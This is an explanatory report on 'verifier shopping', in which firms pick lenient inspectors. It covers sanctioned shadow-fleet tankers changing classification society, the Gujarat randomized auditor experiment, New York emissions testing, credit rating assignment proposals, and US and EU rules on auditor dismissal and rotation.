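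It is hard to separate the effect of supervision from other causes. A weak society might leave the bottom of the list because it improved or because its clients stopped calling at European ports. The recent rise in detentions could reflect worse surveys, better targeting by inspectors, or older ships. Ships aged 20 or more accounted for 52% of incidents in 2024, up from 43% a decade earlier, according to DNV data quoted by S&P Global. The increase suggests that the fleet is ageing, but it doesn't show that old ships became more dangerous.

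The Tokyo MoU, a similar agreement in the Asia-Pacific region, more confidently credits port inspections with helping to eliminate substandard ships, citing a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate (World Ports, *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). Inspections probably do help, since they force owners to repair the defects found. But better ship design or stricter insurers could also have reduced casualties while detentions fell, and the organisation is judging its own work.

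### Tankers that lost their class

Western sanctions on Russian oil created a large group of ships that the leading societies no longer wanted to certify. The "shadow fleet" consists of mostly old tankers, often with hidden owners, that carry oil from sanctioned countries. S&P Global's *Maritime shadow fleet* (2025) counted 940 of them, or 17% of the world's larger tankers. Their average age was 20 years, and 12% sailed under false flags, meaning they claimed a registration they didn't have.

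Lloyd's Register and DNV announced in 2022 that they were withdrawing from Russian clients. The Indian Register of Shipping, also an IACS member, then took on many of those clients' tankers, as Verma and Saul (2022) reported that June in *Russian Oil Tankers Get Their Safety Certification From India via Dubai Company*. At one point about a third of the tankers the Indian Register classed belonged to the shadow fleet, according to Lloyd's List's *Russia’s dark fleet tankers shift class to India Shipping Register*.

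The Indian Register later dropped them too. In February 2024 the United States sanctioned Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, and 14 of its tankers. By May, 12 of the 14 had moved from the Indian Register to the Russian one, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The Indian Register has removed 235 ships, mainly oil tankers, since 2023, its chairman Arun Sharma said in MarineLink's *India's Ship Certifier Cancels Certification for More Than 200 Vessels Amidst Sanctions* (2026).

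These moves differ from ordinary verifier shopping because the societies left the owners, and they left because of sanctions, regardless of the ships' condition. But the result can be the same as if an owner had sought a more lenient society. Sharma, in *Safety Oversight Must Not be Pushed Out of Sight*, warns that a ship that loses its class may keep trading under "a weaker technical regime". He has an interest in arguing that established societies are valuable, and some of the tankers went to an experienced society in Russia. Still, his warning matches an earlier case in which societies dropped tankers carrying Iranian and Venezuelan oil. Those tankers continued to operate in a regulatory "no man's land", according to Lloyd's List's *Subterfuge shipping investigation*.

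Withdrawing a ship's certificate improves safety only if the ship then has to stop sailing. Ordinary ships have to stop because their owners' insurers and customers require certification by a recognised society. A shadow tanker may keep sailing, because its customers have already accepted greater risks to get the oil.

### What port and coastal states can do

EU-recognised societies must report every withdrawal of class to the port inspectors' database within 72 hours, so European port authorities know which ships to look for. They can then inspect those ships and detain them if necessary.

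But a tanker carrying Russian oil to India does not need to visit a European port. It can load in Russia, whose membership of the Paris MoU has been suspended since 2022, and sail past the coasts of the other members. The Paris MoU acknowledges that such ships fall outside its normal inspections.

The remaining data can be misleading. The Russian Register isn't among the societies with ten or more inspections in 2025, yet it keeps its high rating on the performance list until July 2027 because of earlier inspections. That rating reflects the ships that still called at European ports and is very little guide to the tankers the Russian Register has since taken on. Similarly, inspectors detained only 2.7% of the oil tankers they visited in 2025, well below the average for all ships, but they probably didn't visit the most worrying tankers.

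Foreign ships generally have a right of passage, so coastal states have fewer powers over passing ships and have concentrated on insurance and registration. Several European countries now check tankers' insurance in the Baltic and North Sea, and they detained more than a dozen tankers in EU waters between 2025 and 2026, according to *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM. In June 2026 British marines boarded a tanker in the English Channel by rope from helicopters (Morgan 2026, *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement*).

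A ship without a valid flag is easier to board because no country can object on its behalf, but boarding it doesn't settle what to do next. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that EU naval forces boarded the sanctioned tanker Soufia1 in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it had no nationality, and released it.

Owners have responded by registering ships in Russia. *The Role of the Russian Flag in Shadow Fleet Operations* (Petrenko, Kravtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined 82 Russian-flagged tankers that carried oil exports in early 2026. Eighteen had previously used false flags, and one had changed flag nine times since 2022. The study identified insurance for only 30 of the 81 it counted as shadow tankers. A genuine Russian flag gives a ship some protection from boarding, and Russia is now making registration faster,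 according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet*. A coastal state that wants to challenge the safety of such a ship must deal with the Russian government.

After an accident, the authorities may have nobody to deal with. In July 2026 the Caroline Bezengi, a sanctioned tanker built in 2001, was breaking up on rocks off Oman with nearly all its tanks full. Cameroon had struck it off its register the month before. The Omani authorities had received no reply from the listed owner, whose permission they would normally need before starting a salvage operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *Oman Faces Environmental Catastrophe off Dhofar Coast From Grounded Tanker*.

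Some shadow tankers may return to ordinary trade, since American officials have discussed what to do with the ones they have seized. INTERTANKO, the independent tanker owners' association, wants them to pass new inspections and obtain recognised class and insurance first, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet*. INTERTANKO's members compete with these ships, but the conditions are reasonable because IACS's transfer rules rely on the old society handing over a trustworthy survey record, and a tanker that has spent years outside the system may not have one.

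## Experiments and data on who picks and pays the inspector

Port records show that ships in poor condition change classification society more often than other ships, but they don't show why. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives clearer evidence of what happens when firms choose their verifiers. In 2009, economists and the state's pollution regulator randomly selected about half of 473 factories and stopped them from choosing their own verifiers. The verifiers of those factories filed far fewer false reports, and the dirtiest of those factories cut their pollution.

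Other evidence, from vehicle tests, supply-chain audits and credit ratings, mostly supports the same conclusion. None of it comes from randomized experiments, so other explanations are harder to rule out.

### How the Gujarat experiment worked

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to have an outside environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

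*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes written rules that looked strict. Auditors needed certification from the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had to be renewed every two years. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

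A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Measuring a typical textile plant's pollution properly cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors while 233 came under a new system with four parts:

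1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later, and did not announce their visits.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

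Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know this might happen, so the comparison shows how they behaved when they expected nobody to check.

### What happened to the reports

| Late in the second year | Plant hired the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
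| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. (The percentages come from Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates for all the pollutants together.)

The readings for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, show how the auditors had been cheating. At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of readings over the limit, while the back-checkers found 59% over it. The auditors reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest measurements will often differ, but that variation would not put so many readings just below the limit.

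Auditors even reported narrow passes for some very clean plants. Writing down a passing result apparently took less work than measuring, which partly explains the false reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could test whether the results were due to better auditors volunteering for the new system, which paid more. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new system. They already knew how to audit honestly, and did so more often when the terms changed.

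False reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Around three in ten plants in each group also filed no audit report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. Assigning auditors does little good for plants that can avoid the audit.

### What happened to the pollution

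About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%.

Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure, the oxygen that bacteria use as they break down waste, a cut of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

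The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to the penalties they expected, so accurate reports would probably have achieved little under a regulator that never punished anyone.

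Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive". The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors to plants, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change separately.

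Under the inequality in the first section, assignment and back-checks should each make leniency less profitable. The higher fee may also have given auditors more to lose if the board struck them off, although they spent most of the increase on taking the measurements.

Under the new system, reported pollution drifted down for a year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy. There was no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks had an effect. When the researchers began back-checking plants that hired their own auditors, auditors who had recently experienced a back-check became more accurate.

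The parts probably also depend on each other. If a regulator back-checks auditors but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If it assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of an audit, they still have a reason to invent readings. And if it pays them more without checking their work, they can keep the extra money and report as before.

The result for rotation is clearer. The old system already limited auditors to three years at the same plant, yet 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. False reporting may have been even worse without the limit, but plants still picked each replacement.

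### What Gujarat adopted

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but did not get the High Court permission they needed until 2015. Gujarat then introduced random assignment and fixed fees. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the board's officials can influence the match, and the plant pays a fixed price. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

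Officials were still not doing back-checks in 2019. They reviewed the audit reports but did not send anyone to measure the pollution again. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

The experiment tested assignment together with back-checks and, in the second year, pay for accuracy. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor who takes a bribe or skips the measurements is much less likely to be caught, so the experiment's 80% figure doesn't measure how well Gujarat's permanent system works.

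India's national auditor, the CAG, later found problems with the permanent system. Its *Other important issues* examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that their air-pollution data did not match the board's own inspections or the continuous monitors at some plants. It doesn't say whether the auditors' figures were too low, so this isn't proof of leniency. But nobody seems to have been following up such mismatches, which back-checks are meant to find. The audit reports were also not public, so local residents couldn't compare them with what they saw and smelled.

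Other Indian states showed interest but didn't follow Gujarat. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations but kept their existing rules, under which plants certified their own compliance. Gujarat already had a court-ordered audit scheme that everyone agreed was broken, whereas the other states would have had to create one.

### Do India's 2025 rules assign auditors at random?

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. The rules allow registered private auditors to supplement the work of the state pollution boards. Almost half of the boards' posts were vacant in March 2025, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

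Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned to projects by "a random assignment method". But rule 3 includes audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's tasks, and rule 12 also refers to tasks from the owner. Mongabay India reads the rules as letting owners hire auditors themselves.

One way to reconcile the provisions is that an owner can request an audit but a lottery picks the auditor. Another is that the lottery applies only when a public authority orders the audit, which would leave companies free to shop for an auditor whenever they commission their own audits. The government can settle the matter by issuing guidelines.

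The rules also leave the size and payment of fees to guidelines. They ban gifts and most financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, but this doesn't remove the pressure that comes from the audit fee. They don't require back-checks. Government inspectors keep their existing powers, and an official's report normally prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's, but conflicts will be found only where an official also visits.

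In March 2026 the ministry appointed the National Productivity Council, a government body, to certify and supervise auditors for five years, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May the council was still telling prospective auditors that application forms would be available soon. Before the appointment, Debadityo Sinha of the Indian think tank Vidhi warned that the supervising agency could become pliant to industry or government. Random assignment protects against companies shopping for auditors, but it won't help much if the agency registers weak ones.

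### Vehicle tests in New York

In New York State, car owners choose where to have their cars' emissions tested, and most testing stations are garages that also sell repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines how competition affects inspectors in this market, using data from 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't attract customers by charging less, but they could offer convenience, good service or a passing result. A mechanic could cheat by clearing the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test.

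A station that failed a car risked losing the owner's future service and repair business, which was worth much more than the test fee. Owners of cars that failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and about half of that was typically gross profit for the garage. Failing a car could also bring in some immediate repair work, but the owner could go elsewhere for a second test.

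The researchers measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles. The average station had 1.6 such rivals. Each additional rival raised the chance that a car would pass by 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood.

Only 7% of cars failed, and one more rival turned an average of roughly one in 80 of those failures into a pass. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect. The researchers estimate that over the four years, at least 39,000 cars passed that would have failed if no station had had a close rival.

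Stations may cluster in places where cars are better maintained, so a higher pass rate near rivals isn't enough to prove leniency. Several comparisons make it more likely:

- Some stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.
- Clearing fault codes was easier to get away with on cars from model years before 2001, because the test rules for them were looser. Competition raised the pass rate for those cars and had almost no effect on newer ones.
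- Luxury-car owners were less likely to switch stations, and competition didn't raise their cars' pass rate.
- New stations, which had to win customers quickly to survive, responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did.

No single innocent explanation easily fits all of these patterns, but Bennett and colleagues caution that the results are not definitively causal, because stations choose where to open. The study also measures only the extra leniency from having close rivals. Earlier studies of an older type of test estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently, so most cheating may have had little to do with nearby competitors.

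Inspectors also seem able to find ways to pass vehicles when the rules change. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Fixed prices don't stop shopping on their own. New York fixed the fee but let customers choose the station, so stations that could not compete on price had more reason to compete on leniency. Gujarat's experiment fixed the fee and also took away the plant's choice of auditor.

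The vehicle data also give reason to doubt that rotating individual inspectors would help. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research which found that inspectors who changed jobs adapted to their new station's pass rate. If leniency comes from the organisation, replacing one of its inspectors with a colleague may change very little.

### Who pays for supply-chain audits

Clothing brands and other large buyers often have auditors check their suppliers' factories for unsafe conditions, child labour and unpaid wages. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) compares the two arrangements using nearly 17,000 audits.

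Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

The finding on repeat visits supports rotating individual auditors. It is some evidence against the doubt raised by the vehicle tests, but the two may both be right, because a new auditor can correct for a colleague's familiarity with a client without changing how strict the whole firm is.

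The finding on payment fits the Gujarat result, but the study didn't assign payers at random. Buyers may pay for audits of the factories they worry about most, and those audits would report more violations even if every auditor were equally strict. The study also compares audit reports only with each other, without back-checks, so it can't show how many violations an auditor missed.

### The plan to assign credit rating agencies

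Credit ratings have the same conflict of interest, because a company that issues bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. More competition does not seem to solve the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond market.

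After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress came close to requiring that credit rating agencies be assigned to issuers rather than chosen by them. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken covering structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. A new board, with a majority of members from the investment industry, would have chosen the agency that gave each product its first rating. The issuer could still have bought additional ratings from agencies of its choice.

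The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced this with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC was then to create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate, which gave it wide discretion not to act. If it did create a system, it was to use the Senate's version unless it found a better alternative.

The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012 as *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*. It gave the arguments for and against several assignment systems and recommended a public discussion rather than any one of them. The SEC held that discussion in May 2013. In 2014 it adopted rules on rating agencies' conflicts of interest and disclosures, but it did not adopt an assignment system.

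Critics had objected that an agency might have less reason to improve its methods if a board assigned it work. They had also warned that investors might treat an assigned rating as officially approved and rely on it too much, while another part of the Dodd-Frank Act directed regulators to rely on ratings less. The board could answer the first objection by giving more work to accurate agencies, but it would then have to measure accuracy, which is much harder for a bond rating than for a pollution reading from a factory chimney.

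In a hypothetical example, an agency rates 200 bonds as having a 1% chance of default over five years, when the true chance is 2%. The board would expect two defaults if the ratings were right, but the true rate would produce four on average. Even at the true rate, the board would have about a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer defaults after five years and finding nothing wrong. Defaults on structured products also tend to cluster in a crisis, so a lenient agency could look accurate for years and then be wrong about many bonds at once. In Gujarat, by contrast, an engineering college could check an audit by taking another sample ten days later.

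## Company auditors: rotation and the reporting of dismissals

Listed companies choose and pay their auditors, much as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. But a US listed company that changes auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any serious recent disagreements with the old auditor. Device makers and shipowners have to tell the public much less about similar changes.

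These announcements help investors spot suspicious changes, but they haven't stopped companies from looking for lenient auditors. Rules that force companies to change audit firms have had mixed results, partly because a new auditor knows the client less well.

### How researchers detect opinion shopping

An auditor's report gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. Most opinions are clean, but a struggling company may get a "going-concern" opinion, in which the auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company can stay in business. This warning can lower the share price and make raising money harder, so managers have a strong reason to avoid it. Accountants call verifier shopping "opinion shopping".

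Early American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new opinions were generally no more favorable, so the researchers concluded that shopping didn't work.

This comparison can mislead. Suppose 100 companies change auditor while their businesses are getting worse. Their old auditors gave 40 of them unfavourable opinions last year, and their new auditors give 50 this year, so changing seems to have done them no good. But if the old auditors would have given 70 unfavourable opinions this year, changing auditor spared 20 companies. (The figures are invented.)

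Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated the missing number for British companies between 1988 and 1994. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the same method to American companies and set it out in detail:

1. Fit a probit model of which companies get unfavourable opinions. The model uses last year's opinion and facts such as profit, debt and size, and allows each to have a different effect when the auditor is new. It includes companies that kept their auditor as well as those that changed.
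2. Use the model to predict two probabilities for every company: the chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor (P₀) and the chance if it changes (P₁). One of these always describes a choice the company didn't make.
3. Fit another probit model, this time of which companies dismiss their auditors:

dismissal score = θ₀ + θ₁ × (P₀ − P₁) + other factors

A higher score means a higher probability of dismissal. If θ₁ is positive, companies tend to dismiss their auditor when a new one is less likely to give an unfavourable opinion. Suppose the first model gives a retailer a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion from its current auditor and a 35% chance from a new one, while a mining company's chances are 20% and 45%. If both companies are shopping for a favourable opinion, the retailer should change auditors and the mining company should keep its current one.

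British companies did behave in this way. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) reports the study's finding that the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice.

The American study covered 828 dismissals and 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor between 1996 and 1998. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. These dismissals came later in the financial year than the others. A company may wait until it can guess its auditor's opinion, or may want to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

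In the United States, the board's audit committee is supposed to guard against shopping for a lenient auditor. Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissals that looked like shopping, but the companies dismissed the auditors anyway. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committees that had objected. Managers may have pushed these members out, or the members may have resigned in protest.

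The method infers motives from published figures. A problem that managers know about but the figures omit could affect both the choice of auditor and the opinion. The method is still a fairer test than comparing opinions before and after a change of auditor.

### Lenient auditors or different opinions?

A company may leave a strict auditor because it sincerely thinks the auditor is wrong, or because it wants one that will give in to pressure. The accounts it publishes afterwards can help distinguish these motives.

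Choi and colleagues found that American companies that changed auditor to get a better opinion later corrected their published accounts more often than other companies. These companies also paid their new auditors higher fees. Both findings are consistent with companies seeking lenient auditors, although a careful auditor might also charge more for a risky client.

The same researchers later studied about 3,560 American companies in financial difficulty. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) reports that 57% of them had shopped for opinions. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the non-shoppers. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers.

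The 57% is probably too high. It includes companies that kept their auditor when the model predicted that staying would bring a better opinion. Most companies keep their auditor every year, so many would fit this pattern without considering the opinion.

The results on misstatements are more convincing, because the researchers didn't use misstatements to identify the shoppers. Shoppers that changed auditor had more misstatements than other companies, while shoppers that kept their auditor did not. The researchers suggest that a new auditor is easier to pressure because it has to keep the client for some time to recover its start-up costs. Shoppers also tended to move to auditors outside the "Big 4" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), and these smaller firms have less reputation to lose.

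Companies also shop for auditors who will accept favourable estimates. Suppose a company buys machines for $24 million and expects them to last eight years, so it records a cost of $3 million a year. If it decides that they will last 12 years, the annual cost falls to $2 million and reported profit rises by $1 million. An auditor may object but can't easily prove how long the machines will last.

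DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, studied 1,528 American companies that changed auditor between 2004 and 2015. A company's chance of choosing to make an accounting revision that raised its profit was about 2% a year in the three years before the change and about 4.5% a year in the three years after. Revisions forced by outside events, such as the settlement of a lawsuit, did not become more common, so general upheaval at these companies is a less likely explanation.

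The companies that made discretionary revisions after changing auditor were also more likely to correct overstated profits later. DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors had knowingly allowed the revisions or missed the problem because they didn't know the client.

A more recent study concerns goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price above the value of the assets acquired. If the acquisition goes badly, the buyer has to write the goodwill down, which embarrasses the managers who approved the deal. Some companies that changed auditor were less likely to report a write-down that year, according to a summary by the Catholic University of America (2026), where one of the researchers works.

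### What a US company must report

When a US listed company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must file a Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular reports. Item 4.01 of the form covers changes of auditor, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K lists what the company must disclose.

1. The company files the form within four business days. It can't wait for its annual report, even if that is due a few days later, according to the law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*.
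2. It states whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor resigned or declined reappointment. It must also disclose any unfavourable opinion in the past two financial years and whether the audit committee or the board approved the change, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains.
3. It describes any disagreement about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides hadn't resolved it. This covers the past two financial years and, as SEC staff explain, the months between the end of the last one and the auditor's departure.
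4. It discloses certain other "reportable events" from the same period, such as a warning from the auditor that it could no longer rely on what managers told it.
5. It asks the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with this account, and files the letter. If the auditor won't write one, the company has to disclose that, according to SEC staff.
6. When it hires a new auditor, it must disclose whether it had consulted that firm in the same period about how to treat a particular transaction or what opinion the firm might give.

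The auditor's letter lets the auditor contradict the company in public. A notified body that refuses to certify a device has no such opportunity to explain its decision to surgeons and patients. Lennox describes a separate professional rule that also required outgoing auditors to notify the SEC themselves, so that the SEC could identify companies that failed to file.

The sixth step addresses the early inquiries that the EU's device rules leave unrecorded, but only those made to the firm that the company hires. A company that sounds out three audit firms and hires the most accommodating one doesn't have to mention its conversations with the other two.

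A company can also move to another office of the same audit firm without any announcement. Smith School of Business' *shopping for a pretty picture or an accurate one* quotes a description of such moves as "under the radar". Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that American companies avoided going-concern opinions by changing office. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the companies that switched went on to have better-quality earnings and a lower risk of bankruptcy. Some may have been looking for an office that understood their business.

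### How informative the notices are

Under the SEC's Item 304, a company that changes auditor must report disagreements with the old one, but it doesn't have to explain the change. The legal education publisher PLI gives an example from September 2008, in which a company announced that its audit committee had hired PwC and that it had not consulted PwC beforehand about the matters in Item 304. The company reported no disagreements or reportable events.

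The change may have been innocent, and PLI treats it as routine. But a company that expected its old auditor to become difficult could have filed much the same notice, because if it switched before the auditor objected, it would have no disagreement to report. Counting the notices that report no disagreement is therefore a poor way to estimate how many changes were innocent.

Notices that do report a disagreement seem to contain useful information. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols that found share prices fell significantly after such disclosures. DeFond and colleagues found that companies reporting disagreements were more likely to make profit-raising revisions after changing auditors.

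The date of a dismissal is useful too, and a company can't make it vague. Auditor changes in the last quarter of the financial year were linked to more frequent and larger revisions that raised profits. A regulator with few staff could start with companies that dismiss their auditors late in the year, whatever reason they give.

Public disclosure should discourage some shopping by making it more expensive. Lennox expected less of it in the United States than in Britain, where companies did not have to tell the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors, but found it in both countries. The risk of a falling share price also gives managers a reason to settle a disagreement with an auditor quietly or to change auditors before one starts.

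### The European duty to explain

Under Article 38 of the EU Audit Directive, a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, and a disagreement about accounting or audit procedures is not a proper ground. If the company dismisses the auditor or the auditor resigns during its term, the company and the auditor must both inform the national audit supervisor and adequately explain the reasons.

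| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The public and the SEC | The audit supervisor |
| What the company must explain | Serious disagreements and certain other events | The reasons for the dismissal or resignation |
| What the auditor must do | Respond to the company's account or decline to | Give its own explanation |
| Whether a company may dismiss an auditor over an accounting disagreement | Yes, if it discloses a serious one | No |

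The European rule is better suited to finding out why a relationship ended, because the supervisor can compare two explanations and ask questions. But investors may never see either explanation. The duty also applies only during the auditor's term, so a company can avoid it by waiting until the appointment expires. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a short public notice and a fuller confidential explanation from each side.

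### Changing the partner

In an audit firm, a senior accountant called the lead partner runs each client's audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after Enron and other accounting scandals, limits lead partners to five years in a row with the same client. A new partner then takes over, but the audit firm can keep the client indefinitely, as a notified body can.

Companies can sometimes shop for an individual audit partner as well as an audit firm. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* found this in China. When a company received a better audit opinion after a change of partner, the new partner had a record of giving clean opinions significantly more often than the old one.

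In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found that Spanish companies, by contrast, successfully shopped for opinions by changing audit firm but not by changing partner. The researchers think different features of an audit market may encourage shopping at the firm and partner levels.

The Spanish evidence is also a reason not to expect too much from compulsory partner rotation. An earlier version of the study, *Opinion shopping* (García Osma, Gill de Albornoz Noguer and De las Heras Cristobal, 2016), found that the "fresh eyes" effect of a voluntary change of partner disappeared when the change was compulsory. Companies still shopped between audit firms under compulsory partner rotation.

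### Changing the firm

EU Regulation 537/2014 requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firm after ten years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if it hires more than one firm to do the audit jointly. The old firm may not audit the company again for the next four years.

Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that changing auditors made audit reports in Britain less accurate because the new auditors knew less about their clients. Lennox warned that compulsory rotation could have the same effect.

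The best interval depends on how long the learning takes. Suppose an auditor misses 20% of serious errors in each of its first two years with a client and 10% a year after that. If the client has to change every ten years, the average is 12%. If it has to change every three years, the average rises to about 17%. Frequent rotation is worth this cost only if long relationships make auditors much more lenient. (These figures are invented.)

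Real results vary, as the review of earlier research in *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) shows.

| Country | What studies of compulsory firm rotation found |
|---|---|
| Italy | New auditors worked more hours for lower fees. One study found signs of worse audits and another found signs of better ones. A third found no benefit beyond that of changing the partner. |
| South Korea | Fees rose and audit quality did not improve. One study found that investors demanded a lower return, a sign of greater trust, but another found that company valuations fell. |
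| Netherlands and India | Audit quality was lower in the auditor's early years with a client. |
| Indonesia | Repeated rotation was associated with lower-quality accounts. |

Most of these studies measure audit quality by "abnormal accruals", the part of reported profit that neither cash nor normal business activity seems to explain. Large abnormal accruals can indicate that managers have manipulated the figures, but they can also have innocent causes. Even so, we would expect more consistent results if firm rotation greatly improved audits.

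Changing auditors also has costs that don't appear in the audit fee. *Switching costs*, a working paper from a British Competition Commission inquiry, lists the staff time needed to run a tender, choose an auditor and teach it about the company. The company also has to fit this work around its annual reporting.

None of the results in the table concerns market concentration. Rotation gives smaller audit firms more contracts to bid for, but a global bank may find that only the Big 4 can do the work. If one of them is the bank's current auditor and another sells it consulting services that an auditor may not provide, the bank has two left to choose from. Rotation would then move large clients among the Big 4 without bringing in a new competitor.

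South Korea has tried both requiring companies to keep the same auditor and requiring them to change. From 2000, companies on its main stock exchange had to keep an auditor for three years at a time. From 2006, they also had to change auditors after six years. Within two years, the regulator proposed repealing the rotation rule, and it ended in 2011.

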